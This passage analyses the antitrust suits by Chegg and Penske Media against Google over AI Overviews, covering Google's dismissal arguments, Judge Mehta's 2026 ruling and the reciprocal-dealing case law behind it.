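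That day, Chegg reported its first results since the dismissal. It had paid off its convertible debt and held $43.6 million in cash and investments. It blamed the fall in academic revenue on lower traffic, fewer subscribers and the wider use of generative AI, and Rosensweig said AI had "hit our business hard". EconoTimes' account of the results mentions neither the suit nor an appeal.

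## Google's case for dismissal

Google filed four motions to dismiss, one against each version of the two companies' complaints. The plaintiffs shared a legal team, and Google complained that Penske had repeated Chegg's allegations "nearly verbatim", according to The Fashion Law's *Google Aims to Shut Down Penske Media Lawsuit Over AI Search* (2025). Google's arguments also barely changed between motions. It argued that a website has no antitrust claim when a search engine becomes more useful and sends the site fewer visitors, however large the loss, so it did not need to deny that the two companies had lost visitors.

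### No promise of visits

Google denies making the bargain that Penske and Chegg describe. In its January 2026 motion, as quoted in Penske Media Corporation's response, Google says it never "promised to deliver" search referral traffic and "cannot force users to click on links". Mealey's *Education Material Provider's AI Antitrust Suit Fails, Google Says* (2025) reports that Google made a similar argument against Chegg, saying nothing in their relationship required it to refer students to Chegg's site instead of showing them an AI answer.

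Google cited two older cases in which a company had bought from another firm to "maintain good relations" or "curry favor". In each case, the court saw a decision by one side rather than an agreement. Google argued that a publisher that opens its site to Google in the hope of visits has likewise made its own business decision, and that Google has promised nothing in return. Penske replied that both courts had ruled on a full record of evidence, and that it had alleged a two-sided exchange.

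### The option to leave

Google also says that publishers can block its crawler with standard web protocols, and that those that allow it do so for "the visibility and discoverability benefits indexing provides". In the Chegg case, it added that publishers decide which parts of their sites to make available, so a claim of coercion was implausible (MLex).

This seems the weakest of Google's main arguments. In almost any tying case, the customer could have avoided the unwanted product by giving up the wanted one too, so courts ask whether the customer had a realistic alternative. Mehta had already written in his 2025 remedies opinion that leaving Google's index was "not a tenable choice" for publishers. Google's point about parts of sites is better, because publishers could limit Google's access without disappearing from its index. A homework site could let Google index a question and withhold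 the solution, though it would lose any visits the solution itself attracted.

Google's description of search listings as a "free service" has a similar weakness. Penske says it provides its content in exchange. It cites *Epic Games v. Apple*, in which the appeals court recognized that a company may offer one group a free product and profit from it in other ways, such as by collecting data. Mehta accepted the same idea when he found that general search services are a market, even though users don't pay for them.

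### AI Overviews as a better product

Google accused Penske of complaining that Google "designs its search results page too well" and of wanting Search "frozen in time". Google said that, under Penske's view, people would have to "speculatively visit websites" to find out whether they had the answer (LexisNexis' *Google defends AI search summaries in Rolling Stone publisher’s lawsuit*).

Antitrust law generally accepts the losses a firm causes others by improving its product, because customers gain. If every such loss could lead to liability, a dominant firm would have a reason to stop improving. Google compares AI Overviews to featured snippets and knowledge panels, the boxes of basic facts it shows about people and places. The Fashion Law's *Google Says AI Overviews Aren’t Anticompetitive in Bid to Dismiss PMC Suit* (2026) reports Google's argument that courts have accepted those features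 as lawful improvements.

Google had made much of this argument to Mehta before, in the states' part of the search case. Google (2022) called its results-page designs "indisputably improvements" and said it was irrelevant whether it could have designed the page differently. In 2023, Mehta threw out the states' claim about specialized search sites such as Yelp and Expedia, but only because the states had too little evidence of harm to competition, a narrower reason than Google's.

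Google makes a similar case in public. When Chegg sued, Google's spokesman said that people find Search more helpful with AI Overviews and use it more, which gives websites new chances to be discovered. Google had argued along the same lines years before AI Overviews existed, in its post *Redesigning Search would harm American consumers and businesses*. It said that mobile results pages had gone from 10 links to an average of 26, and that Google sent sites billions of visits every day. Such claims could do little to help Google on a motion to dismiss, because the court had to accept the plaintiffs' account of their traffic. Google instead argued that the benefits of AI Overviews were "facially apparent", meaning that a judge could see them without evidence.

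Penske replied that it objected to Google's use of monopoly power to get content for AI Overviews, and that it wasn't asking the court to outlaw the feature itself. It also quoted *Allied Orthopedic v. Tyco* (2010), in which a federal appeals court wrote that product changes "are not immune from antitrust scrutiny".

That case helps Penske less than the quotation suggests. Tyco won, even though its redesigned blood-oxygen monitors didn't work with competitors' cheaper sensors. The court held that a real improvement is lawful unless some other anticompetitive conduct accompanies it. Penske's theory could fit that rule, but only if Penske shows that the way Google gets its content is anticompetitive in itself.

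*United States v. Microsoft* (2001), which binds Mehta, also partly supports each side. The appeals court said judges should be very skeptical of attacks on a dominant firm's product design. It still condemned Microsoft for mixing its browser's code into Windows and making the browser hard to remove, because Microsoft offered no good justification. Google has an obvious justification for AI Overviews, since many users like a quick answer. The benefit to users of not giving publishers a separate opt-out is less clear, except that the summaries have more pages to draw on.

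Google added that getting content for free merely lowers its costs, which antitrust law encourages. It cited a 2018 decision in which Philadelphia taxi companies lost a suit against Uber. Penske answered that the court in that case had approved of lower costs that lead to better products and lower prices, whereas Google's savings would eventually leave it with worse material to search. Google called that prediction "sky-is-falling hyperbole".

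### *Trinko* and the right to refuse

Google's main argument in its motion is that it may lawfully refuse to deal on Penske's terms. It relies mainly on the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004).

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required established local telephone companies to share their networks with competitors. In New York, AT&T sold local service over Verizon's network. A law firm that was an AT&T customer accused Verizon of giving its rivals' customers worse service than its own customers, and sued under the Telecommunications Act and the Sherman Act. An appeals court let the antitrust claim proceed, but the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Verizon. Antonin Scalia wrote for six justices that the Sherman Act did not itself require Verizon to share its network. The other three would have rejected the claim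 because the law firm's injury was too indirect.

Scalia worried that forced sharing would discourage investment, both by the monopolist and by rivals who could use its facilities instead of building their own. The Heritage Foundation's *Justice Scalia, Monopolization, and Economic Efficiency* quotes his concern that it would also make courts "act as central planners", because a judge would have to set the price and other terms. He also worried that competitors forced to negotiate might collude.

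The concern about central planning applies quite well to Penske's demand for payment, because someone would have to decide what one article is worth to one AI Overview and whether a famous magazine should get more than a local paper. The concern applies less well to a demand for a separate opt-out, since no one would have to set a price. Google began testing such a control in June 2026.

The concern about investment partly favors Penske. Verizon had built the network its rivals wanted to use. Google built its search engine, but Penske paid for the articles and says Google is the one "free-riding". If the concern is that people will invest less when others can use the results cheaply, it applies to journalism as well as to telephone lines.

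### The *Aspen Skiing* exception

A monopolist's right to refuse has limits. The best-known example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Aspen Skiing Co. v. Aspen Highlands Skiing Corp* (1985).

One company owned three of Aspen's four ski mountains, and Highlands owned the fourth. The town's ski operators had sold a joint ticket since 1962 and divided the revenue according to how many skiers used each mountain. For the 1978–79 season, the larger company offered to continue only if Highlands took a fixed 12.5% of the revenue, well below its historical average. One of the larger company's directors later said he had wanted to make "an offer that [it] could not accept."

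Highlands turned the offer down, and the joint ticket ended. Highlands then tried to create its own package using the larger company's lift tickets, but the company refused to sell them even at full retail price. Highlands' market share fell from 20.5% in 1976–77 to 12.5% three seasons later. A jury found that the larger company had monopolized the market, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict. The company had turned away paying customers and offered no efficiency reason for doing so, which suggested that it was giving up money to weaken a rival.

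In *Trinko*, the Court placed *Aspen Skiing* "at or near the outer boundary" of liability under Section 2. Verizon had never dealt with its rivals voluntarily, so its poor service didn't show that it was giving up a profitable arrangement. Applied Antitrust, a collection of teaching notes, lists the usual elements of the *Aspen Skiing* exception: an earlier course of dealing, its termination, a sacrifice of short-term profit, and an expectation of earning more later because competition has weakened.

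| | *Aspen Skiing* | *Trinko* | Google and Penske |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier dealing | Voluntary | Required by statute | Voluntary |
| What changed | The joint ticket ended | Rivals' customers got worse service | Listing continues, but Google uses the pages for more |
| Short-term sacrifice | Refused full-price sales | None shown | None apparent |
| Plaintiff | Smaller rival | Rival's customer | Supplier of content that also claims to be a rival in publishing |

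Penske argues that Google solicited publishers' pages for years and then changed the terms in its own favor. Google answers that it never ended any course of dealing, because it still indexes Penske's sites.

Penske's comparison has some basis, since the ski company also began by demanding worse terms, and Highlands could have kept the joint ticket by accepting them. But the exception offers Penske little help. Google doesn't appear to have sacrificed anything, and its internal documents described grounding as a possible source of revenue, which looks like an ordinary profit motive. The appeals court's description of the exception in *New York v. Meta* (2023) also refers to earlier dealing with "rivals", while Penske's first answer to *Trinko* is that it is Google's supplier in search, not its competitor.

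### A refusal or a condition

Penske's better reply is that *Trinko* doesn't apply, because the suit challenges a condition on dealing rather than a refusal to deal. Tying and reciprocal dealing both involve such conditions, and Penske says *Trinko* didn't change the law on either.

The same condition can be worded as a tie ("we will list you only if we may summarize you") or as a refusal to deal ("we refuse to list publishers that we may not summarize"), so the wording can't settle which it is. If Google could defeat a claim by choosing the second wording, a monopolist could defend almost any tie the same way.

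In 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema rejected a very similar argument from Google in the government's case over advertising technology. Google ran an exchange where advertisers bid for space on websites, and publishers needed Google's ad server to get the exchange's bids in real time. Brinkema found that this was tying, even if one could also describe it as a "conditional refusal to deal". Penske also cites *Chase Manufacturing v. Johns Manville* (2023), in which a dominant maker of pipe insulation allegedly threatened to stop supplying distributors that bought from a new competitor. The appeals court said the trial judge should have looked at the practical effect of the threats instead of treating them as a simple refusal.

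These decisions are good authority against using *Trinko* to dismiss every claim about a condition. But the conditions they involved took business from a competitor. Publishers had a strong reason to avoid other companies' ad servers, and distributors had a strong reason to avoid the new insulation. The Supreme Court's main reciprocity case, *FTC v. Consolidated Foods* (1965), concerned a similar danger. After a large food company bought a maker of dried onion and garlic, the food company's suppliers had reason to buy from that subsidiary rather than from its competitors, in order to keep the parent's orders.

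Google's condition doesn't stop Penske from selling the same article to OpenAI or Perplexity. Google calls content "non-rivalrous", meaning one company's use doesn't leave less for others. It also cites the licensing deals in Penske's complaint as proof that other AI companies can buy what they need. Penske used those deals to show that its content has a price, but they also make it harder to argue that Google has shut anyone out.

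Penske responds that a monopolist can harm competition without excluding rivals completely, here through the cost advantage it gets from free content. This theory is plausible but fits the decided cases less closely than Penske suggests. Penske takes its main definition of coercive reciprocal dealing from *Key Enterprises v. Venice Hospital* (1990), an opinion that the same appeals court later vacated on other grounds. Google also argued that courts have too little experience with reciprocal dealing claims to treat the practice as automatically illegal, especially when it is new and involves technology.

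On these authorities, Penske has the better argument about *Trinko*, which doesn't seem enough on its own to end the case. Even if Penske won on that point, it would still have to overcome Google's argument about exclusion, which is stronger than Penske's.

### Neither customers nor rivals

Google's last main argument concerns who may sue. It says the customers in general search are the people who search, and the rivals are other search engines. In its September 2025 reply, Google argued that Chegg was neither, and that a reduction in a "costless benefit" from Google could not support an antitrust claim (MLex). Penske says it participates in the market as both a supplier of content and a buyer of visits. Judge Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected both roles for the newspaper publishers in *Helena*.

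The publishers could try to avoid this problem by suing over a market in which they do compete with Google. Chegg alleged a market for online educational publishing, but Google said it had no market power there, as MLex's *Google moves to dismiss Chegg’s US antitrust claims over AI answers* (2025) reports. Google called Penske's broader market for online publishing "massively overbroad" because it took in nearly all the information on the internet, which no company could monopolize. Together these arguments put the publishers in a difficult position, because they don't compete with Google in search, where it has a monopoly, and it is hard to show that Google has or could get a monopoly in publishing.

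Google also challenged Penske's unjust enrichment claim, saying Penske had not shown the fraud, coercion or mistaken transfer that such a claim requires.

In January 2026, Google asked Mehta to dismiss Penske's suit with prejudice, which would prevent Penske from filing the same claims again. Google said the plaintiffs' lawyers were "now on their fourth complaint" about the same conduct, counting two versions each of Chegg's and Penske's complaints (MLex, *Google seeks dismissal with prejudice of amended publisher antitrust claims*, 2026). In its final brief, filed on March 5, Google accused Penske of inventing an "unspoken, unwritten 'bargain'" that would forbid Google to improve Search whenever doing so reduced Penske's traffic (MLex, *Google files reply supporting dismissal of Penske Media's US antitrust claims*, 2026).

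## What the judge decided on September 30, 2026

In March 2026, Google filed its last brief against Penske, and Mehta dismissed *Helena*, the newspaper publishers' suit. Chegg and Penske had reason to fear that he would dismiss their cases in the same way, without hearing from them.

### The request for a hearing

In early May, the two companies asked to argue against Google's motions in person. They said that their claims and briefs differed from those in *Helena* in ways that should change the result, according to MLex's *Chegg, Penske Media seek oral argument on Google's motions to dismiss* (2026).

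Mehta denied Chegg and Penske's request for oral argument almost at once. In his order, quoted in MLex's *Chegg, Penske Media denied US motion for oral argument* (2026), he called the request "unnecessary" and said he would set argument "if needed" when he was ready to take up the motions. He gave no view on whether the cases differed from *Helena*. By late August he had evidently decided that argument would help, because he held a hearing on Google's motion to dismiss Penske's suit.

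### "Really unfair"

The public account of that hearing comes from Jason Kint, who runs Digital Content Next, a trade association for online publishers. He attended and described the exchange in tweets, which Search Engine Journal reported in *Judge In Penske Vs Google Says AI Situation "Seems Really Unfair"* (2026).

According to Kint, Google's lawyers repeatedly called AI Overviews a "product improvement". They described the old exchange of publishers' pages for visits from Google as a "vague historical course of dealing". Mehta responded that it "all seems really unfair". He said that publishers lack control over how Google uses their content and that Google built its improvement "on the backs of the publishers". He also said that a market was forming for the material that companies feed to generative AI.

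Kint is not a neutral witness. Digital Content Next represents companies that would gain from a ruling against Google, and Kint mocked Google's argument while reporting it. Kint quotes only a few words at a time, without the surrounding questions and answers. But the quotations fit what Mehta wrote about publishers before and after the hearing, so Kint probably got the words right.

The remarks were a poor guide to the outcome. Search Engine Journal concluded that Penske's case might survive. It also reported that Mehta contrasted Google with AI companies that pay for content, but Kint's tweet attributed that contrast to Penske, which cited OpenAI and Perplexity.

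Mehta's most promising remark for Penske, that product improvements "are not immune from antitrust scrutiny", repeated words Penske's brief had quoted from *Allied Orthopedic v. Tyco*, a case the defendant won. A judge can agree with that statement and still find a particular complaint inadequate. Judges also use hearings to test arguments, so pressing Google's lawyers hard did not commit Mehta to ruling against them.

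### The result, claim by claim

Five weeks later, Mehta granted Google's motions against both companies. He found that they did not "plead facts sufficient to establish the particular antitrust violations they alleged", as quoted in The A.V. Club's *Judge tosses out antitrust lawsuits against Google*.

The antitrust writer Madhavi Singh (2026), in *The Government Should Bring the Next Case Against Google for AI*, gives the fullest account of Judge Mehta's reasons for rejecting the reciprocal dealing and tying claims. Singh is critical of Google but describes the decision carefully. The Japanese trade journalist 久遠 (2026), in *グーグルのAI Overviews訴訟、米連邦地裁がCheggとPenske Mediaの請求を却下*, covers two claims that Singh does not discuss.

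| Claim | Reason for dismissal | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal dealing | The companies expected visits from Google but did not show that it had agreed to supply them | Singh |
| Tying search referral traffic to the supply of content | Google does not promise publishers any particular amount of traffic in exchange for content | Singh |
| Tying AI Overviews to Google Search | Penske did not plausibly show that they are separate products | Singh |
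| Attempted monopolization | The definition of the market was too vague | 久遠 |
| Monopoly maintenance | Not reported | |
| Monopoly leveraging | Not reported | |
| Unjust enrichment | Mehta ended the claim without examining it | 久遠 |

The reciprocal dealing and tying claims concern the same condition, that a publisher must let Google use its content if it wants visits from Search. Reciprocal dealing requires an agreement to exchange content for visits, while tying requires only that Google make the visits conditional on use of the content, so Mehta needed a further reason to reject the tying claim.

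Published accounts don't explain what happened to the monopoly maintenance claim, which was the closest to Mehta's 2024 finding against Google and doesn't require an agreement. Campbell (2026), in *Judge dismisses lawsuits claiming Google's AI Overviews siphon web traffic*, says only that neither suit made a compelling case that Google was leveraging its search monopoly.

The claim must have failed, since Mehta dismissed both complaints. One likely reason is that it depended on the reciprocal dealing theory. If Google imposes no unlawful condition on publishers, it is only using, without payment, pages that their owners have left open to it. That may give Google a cost advantage over rivals that pay, but such an advantage is not illegal in itself. This is an inference, and Mehta may have had another reason.

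The unjust enrichment claim arose under California law. Federal judges often decline to decide state-law claims once the federal claims are gone, which usually leaves the plaintiff free to bring them in state court. Mehta may have done the same here, since he reportedly ended the claim without examining it. If so, he expressed no view on whether Google owes the companies money under state law.

### Whether Chegg and Penske can file again

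Google had asked Mehta to bar Penske from refiling, and Penske had asked for a chance to amend its complaint. Neither Abu-Fadel, who relays Reuters' report of the ruling, nor Rao says which request Mehta granted.

If Mehta allowed the companies to refile, they could try to fill the gaps he found, for example with evidence that someone at Google had promised visits to a particular publisher. If he barred refiling, they could revive these claims only by appealing. Under the federal rules, a dismissal for failure to state a claim normally counts as a final decision on the merits unless the judge says otherwise, so it would favor Google if Mehta didn't specify.

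A bar on refiling would apply to Chegg and Penske but not to other publishers. A district judge's rulings also do not bind other judges, even in the same court.

### Sympathy for publishers and a role for Congress

Rao quotes Mehta as writing that he was not "unsympathetic to the situation publishers now find themselves in". Abu-Fadel reports that he also sympathized with other creators whose content Google repurposes without paying. But Mehta wrote that the economic harm innovation may cause was "an issue for Congress", and that antitrust law could not substitute for lawmakers' power to address it.

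The judge distinguished harm from illegality. New products often ruin older businesses without breaking any law. Phone navigation apps, for instance, took away most of the demand for standalone GPS devices, but antitrust law did not entitle their makers to any remedy.

Publishers can fairly object that the phone apps didn't need the older devices to work, whereas Google writes AI Overviews from publishers' pages. This is probably the most sympathetic part of their case, but it is mainly an objection to Google using their work without paying. Congress could address that directly by changing copyright law or requiring payment, while a court applying the Sherman Act can address it only if the conduct also harms competition in a way the Act forbids.

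Abu-Fadel points out that Mehta left the decision on whether to intervene to Congress without saying that it should. A year earlier, in the government's case, Mehta had similarly sympathized with publishers but declined to order an opt-out. His remarks may help publishers lobby for legislation, since they come from the judge who found that Google holds an illegal monopoly, but they did not help Chegg and Penske.

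### Broader readings of the ruling

Mehta applied antitrust law to the complaints and found that they didn't meet its requirements. Some news reports made the decision sound much broader. Bryant (2026), in *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of Articles Dismissed*, wrote that, according to Mehta, antitrust laws don't apply to AI Overviews of news stories. If Mehta had believed that, he would not have needed to consider whether the parties had an agreement or whether AI Overviews were a separate product.

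Ars Technica instead concluded, in a passage reproduced in Slashdot's *Judge Dismisses Chegg and Penske Antitrust Lawsuits Targeting Google AI Search* (2026), that "antitrust law doesn't apply" because Google never had a "formal arrangement" with either company. This is wrong about both main sections of the Sherman Act. Section 1 requires an agreement, but it doesn't have to be formal, and courts can infer one from how companies behave. Chegg and Penske tried to show an unwritten agreement, but the A.V. Club reports that Mehta rejected the idea that a "historical course of dealing" implied one. That was a judgment about what they had alleged, not a rule that unwritten agreements don't count. Section 2 covers much that a monopolist does alone, without any agreement.

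Mehta rejected Penske's claim that Google ties AI Overviews to Search because he saw the two as one integrated product. That claim concerned what Google gives to people who search, so a missing contract can't explain the whole result either.

MobileSyrup's *Judge dismisses antitrust lawsuits over Google AI Overviews* (2026) comes closer, but it overstates the ruling by reporting that the AI features in Search can take visitors away from websites without breaking antitrust law. Mehta decided only that the facts in the complaints didn't amount to the violations the companies named. He didn't hear evidence or clear the features. PYMNTS's *US Judge Dismisses Publisher Antitrust Cases Against Google Over AI Search* (2026) is more accurate in saying that the legal theories in these cases failed and that the dispute over payment remains. Mehta also didn't decide whether Google's use of publishers'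 work infringes copyright, which neither company had asked him to do.

Mehta took the companies' lost visitors as given and still found no violation, so it would also be misleading to call the decision a technicality. Better traffic data alone wouldn't have saved these claims. Another publisher could sue on the same theories before a different judge, but that judge would have Mehta's reasoning to consider, and few judges know Google's search business as well as he does.

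### Reactions

Abu-Fadel reports that Google, Chegg and Penske did not immediately respond to Reuters' requests for comment. Neither Abu-Fadel nor PYMNTS quotes a publishers' group on the ruling, though Kint had followed the hearing closely.

According to Rao, the technology news site The Information said the ruling leaves the publishers few options beyond licensing deals with Google. If so, they would negotiate from a weak position. A company usually pays for a license because it can't otherwise get the material or because it fears a lawsuit. Google already has the publishers' pages, and Mehta's ruling made the threat of an antitrust suit much weaker.

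Singh is more hopeful. She counts three dismissals by Mehta in seven months, including *Helena*, and calls them a setback. But she says they don't settle whether Google's conduct violates the Sherman Act, because he rejected only the theories in front of him. In her view, the plaintiffs had trouble identifying the right products for a tying claim. She would start from the fact that Google acquires publishers' content for two distinct purposes, which are search indexing and AI training and grounding. A publisher that wants Google to index its pages must also let Google use them for AI. She would base the case on monopsony, Google's power as a buyer of that content.

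She also thinks the government should bring it, because the antitrust agencies are better equipped for a new claim on this scale. An agency can demand documents before it sues, so its complaint can contain facts that a private plaintiff would not see until discovery. It also doesn't have to show that it was injured itself.

Singh's approach would avoid the question of whether Google promised anyone visits, because the condition she describes concerns how Google acquires content. But the approach is not entirely new, since Penske had already cited Google's price of zero as a sign of monopsony. The government would also have to answer one of Google's better arguments, that publishers are still free to sell the same articles to every other AI company.

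## Was there an agreement between Google and the publishers?

Mehta dismissed the reciprocal dealing claims because Chegg and Penske described visits they hoped to get from Google, but no agreement by Google to supply them. He had found much the same about the newspaper publishers in *Helena*. Whether he was right depends partly on what counts as an agreement. The companies had little evidence that Google promised anyone visitors. It is easier to argue that Google set a condition and publishers gave in to it, and some courts have treated that as an agreement too.

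### How Mehta got from an expectation to a dismissal

Published accounts quote only parts of the opinion, but they show the main steps.

1. Reciprocal dealing requires two parties that agree to buy from one another, as Singh summarizes the rule. Google and the publishers don't pay each other, so the purchases would have to be a kind of barter, in which Google gets content and pays for it with visits.
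2. Google said the companies had alleged no such agreement. Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Overview Lawsuit Dismissed*, quotes Mehta's summary of this argument, that Google never promised to "sell" the companies "any traffic whatsoever" in exchange for "buying" their content. Mehta agreed that the claims were not plausible.
3. He looked in the complaints for facts that would show a deal. By Schwartz's account, he found no negotiated terms, no commitments and no communications in which both sides assented to anything.
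4. That left the companies' "expectation" that Google would send visitors if they made their content available for free. Rao quotes Mehta's answer: "an expectation is not an agreement". In his view, sending people to websites is just what a search engine ordinarily does.

The remark about how search engines work probably matters more than the catchier line before it. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court threw out a claim that regional phone companies had agreed to stay out of one another's territory. Each company had its own reasons to stay out, so the fact that they all did didn't suggest an agreement. Mehta seems to have reasoned similarly. A search engine has to copy pages and link to them to be useful, whether or not it has a deal with anyone, so years of crawling and linking don't suggest an agreement either.

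Mehta probably wasn't insisting on a formal contract, since a few emails could have supplied the assent he found missing. Tobitt (2026) nevertheless emphasizes formality in *Penske AI Overviews lawsuit dismissed because 'no formal bargain' struck with Google*.

### Onions, garlic and reciprocal buying

John Mark Newman, the antitrust professor, told CJR that Penske was using a theory "developed for physical conglomerate markets". A conglomerate owns several kinds of business, so a company that sells to one division could also be a customer of another. The conglomerate can then offer to buy from that company if it buys in return, or threaten to withhold orders if it doesn't. The Supreme Court ruled on such a case in *FTC v. Consolidated Foods* (1965).

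Consolidated Foods owned food-processing plants, a wholesale business and grocery stores. In 1951 it bought Gentry, which made dried onion and garlic. Consolidated bought food from many processors, many of which used dried onion and garlic. A processor that wanted to keep Consolidated's orders now had a reason to buy from Gentry, even if another company's onion was better.

Another company's onion *was* better. Gentry's president repeatedly admitted that its main competitor, Basic Vegetable Products, made the superior product. Together the two firms had almost 90% of the market. Their shares changed as follows after the merger:

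| | Onion, just before the merger | Onion, 1958 | Garlic, 1950 | Garlic, 1958 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentry | 28% | 35% | 51% | 39% |
| Basic | 60% | 57% | 36% | 50% |

The Federal Trade Commission ordered Consolidated to sell Gentry. An appeals court reversed the order, mainly because ten years of sales after the merger seemed to show little harm to competition. According to the excerpt in vLex's *Consolidated Foods Corporation v. FTC*, the court accepted that Consolidated had openly used its purchasing power to win business for Gentry "in a number of instances", though not as a company-wide policy.

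The Supreme Court sided with the Commission. Justice William O. Douglas wrote that "Reciprocity was tried over and again and it sometimes worked." The loss in garlic was awkward for this view, but he noted that Gentry, despite its inferior product, had gained seven points in onion and limited its garlic loss to twelve. He objected that reciprocity brought "an irrelevant and alien factor" into a choice between products, because a processor had to consider who was buying its own goods when it should have been comparing onions.

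Penske's position resembles the processors' in some ways. Google can withhold visits to get content for its AI, much as Consolidated could withhold orders to get onion sales. But Penske's brief doesn't make this comparison and cites the case only for the general point that reciprocity is anticompetitive. It could have made more of a footnote in which Douglas quotes the economist Corwin Edwards. Edwards wrote that reciprocal buying may rest on an informal understanding that is "scarcely distinguishable from a mere policy of cultivating the good will" of a big customer. He added that each company's willingness to buy is "conditioned upon the expectation that the other company will make reciprocal purchases".

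So the Supreme Court's main case on reciprocity includes a description of the practice in terms of expectations, which Mehta found insufficient. This counts against his reasoning, but there are two good answers to it.

*Consolidated Foods* was a merger case. Section 7 of the Clayton Act, a 1914 antitrust statute, forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition, and a challenger doesn't have to prove an agreement to use the advantage that a merger creates. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had found that Gentry would benefit from its connection with Consolidated even "without any action on the latter's part". Justice John Marshall Harlan, who agreed with the result, wrote that the same record would not have supported any case under the FTC Act's general ban on unfair methods of competition.

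The other answer is that Edwards had expectations on both sides in mind, with each company buying because it expects the other to buy. Penske can easily show that it opens its pages to Google in the hope of visits. It has much less evidence that Google links to a particular *Variety* article to get something from *Variety*, because Google has an obvious reason to link to any page its users want.

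### A shared understanding or one side's hope

Later courts had to decide when reciprocity amounts to an agreement under the Sherman Act. In *United States v. General Dynamics* (1966), a defense contractor had bought Liquid Carbonic, a maker of industrial gases, and pressed its suppliers to buy their gas from the new subsidiary. The trial court distinguished pressure by a stronger company from a swap between equals, and called coercive reciprocity "inimical to a competitive economic society", a phrase that Penske Media Corporation quotes. The phrase describes well what is wrong with coercion, but it doesn't establish how little evidence of an understanding is enough.

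Google relied on *Great Escape v. Union City Body* (1986) and the earlier *Airco* case, in which one company had bought from another to stay on good terms with it. In *Great Escape*, the appeals court recognized that such a decision can "involve some degree of reciprocity" and still be one company's own choice. For example, a printer might take its staff to lunch at a restaurant that buys its menus from it. The restaurant may be pleased and order more menus, but the two have not agreed on anything.

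Penske drew its contrast from *United States v. Empire Gas* (1975), another case Google had cited. The trial court in that case used the phrase "bilateral understanding", and Penske says it pleaded exactly that, an exchange that both sides understood and carried out for years.

The definition in *Key Enterprises v. Venice Hospital* (1990), a dispute over the sale of home medical equipment, suits Penske better. It requires one party to have enough market power to "unduly influence" another into treating it better than a free market would dictate, and the other to act "in conformity with the reciprocal arrangement". It doesn't mention an express promise by the stronger party. By Penske's account, Google has that power and publishers conform. But the appeals court later vacated the opinion, so it is weak authority. Even this definition also assumes that there is an arrangement for the weaker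 party to conform to.

That last requirement is difficult for publishers to meet. Suppose restaurants give free meals to inspectors from a guidebook company, which lists the restaurants it likes. The owners expect the listings to bring in customers. If the company then starts printing the restaurants' recipes so that readers can cook at home, the owners have good reason to be angry, but they would struggle to name a promise that the company broke. Their case would be much stronger if the company had told them it would list them in exchange for free meals.

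### Penske's argument from a long course of dealing

Penske says such an understanding developed over many years. According to the complaint, Google has said that publishers who contribute good content to its index "are rewarded with search traffic". Penske also quotes Microsoft, which runs a competing search engine. Microsoft wrote in February 2026 that the open web rested on "an implicit value exchange" between publishers and services such as search.

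Implicit agreements are common. Someone who gets a haircut at a barbershop owes the usual price even if nobody mentioned it, because barbers don't cut strangers' hair for free. Conduct is good evidence of an agreement when it would make little sense without one. Google has reason to crawl publishers' sites with or without an agreement, so the long history of crawling helps Penske less than it might seem to. Microsoft's statement has a related weakness. It describes how search engines and publishers across the whole web have operated, and a custom that broad is not obviously a contract between any two of them.

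Google also argued that it could not have promised visits, because it can't make people click. Penske convincingly answers that Google's side of the bargain was to provide "search distribution", meaning a place on the results page that brings in readers. A newsstand owner who agrees to display a magazine has made an agreement without promising that anyone will buy a copy. The lack of a fixed amount of traffic should not by itself have ruled out an agreement.

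Unlike the newsstand owner, who has agreed to display the magazine, Google tells site owners that it does not guarantee it will crawl a page or show it in results, even if the page follows all the rules. If Google dropped *Billboard* from its index, Penske would have trouble pointing to a commitment that Google had broken.

Penske's objection that the courts in *Great Escape* and *Airco* had full records of evidence has some merit. Whether a practice reflects an understanding is partly a question of fact, and the relevant letters and emails, if they exist, are in Google's files. But Whitford (2025) reports in *Penske Media fails to show reciprocal dealing in US AI search case* that Google had objected from its first motion against Penske that neither company alleged even a "prerequisite agreement". Penske amended its complaint after that motion, but by Schwartz's account Mehta still found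 no facts showing a meeting of minds, and without such facts he did not have to accept the assertion that there was an agreement.

Jason Kint, the head of the online publishers' trade group, dismissed this kind of reasoning as "legal technicalities and antitrust mumbo jumbo" in a statement that Schwartz reproduces. But the agreement requirement has a purpose, because Section 1 applies to firms of any size. If habit and hope were enough for an agreement, every website would have one with every search engine, and a small search engine that redesigned its results page could have to defend the change under Section 1.

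### When giving in counts as agreeing

Penske also argues that publishers across the industry submitted to Google's terms, and that their submission is the "combination" that Section 1 forbids. This argument doesn't depend on any promise of visits, and the older case law supports it more than it supports the implied bargain.

An agreement can be unlawful even if one side accepted it unwillingly. In *Perma Life Mufflers v. International Parts* (1968), Midas dealers sued over franchise agreements that restricted where they bought parts and what they charged. The Supreme Court said a dealer could claim that a combination existed between himself and Midas from the day he unwillingly complied. In *Systemcare v. Wang Laboratories* (1997), a federal appeals court held that a contract between a seller and a buyer satisfies Section 1's requirement of joint action when the seller forces the buyer to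 accept a tie. Under these decisions, Google couldn't defend itself by saying that publishers had no real choice, because that would be part of the publishers' own case.

But Midas's dealers and Wang's customers had contracts, and the cases without contracts help Penske less. In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), a soap maker announced the prices it wanted shops to charge and said it would stop supplying those that charged less. The Supreme Court held that a company may announce such terms and refuse to deal with anyone who ignores them. Shops did not make an agreement just by quietly complying.

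A company loses this protection if it goes further. The Supreme Court found a combination in *United States v. Parke, Davis* (1960), where a drug maker enlisted wholesalers to cut off discounting pharmacies and used one pharmacy's assurance that it would stop advertising discounts to persuade others to stop too. In *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984), the Court explained that the evidence must show both that the manufacturer sought the dealer's acquiescence to a suggested price and that the dealer communicated it, because compliance alone isn't enough.

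Google's conduct looks most like Colgate's. Google published its rules for crawling and AI features, and publishers left their sites open. Penske might argue that a publisher communicates with Google through its robots.txt file, which it uses to tell Google's crawler what it may fetch. That argument is somewhat persuasive when a publisher knows the consequences and deliberately lets Googlebot in. The head of People Inc. explained the choice publicly: "if we block them, we then block search also." But Google also crawls sites that have no robots.txt file, so in many cases the only evidence of a publisher's supposed acceptance is that it didn't object.

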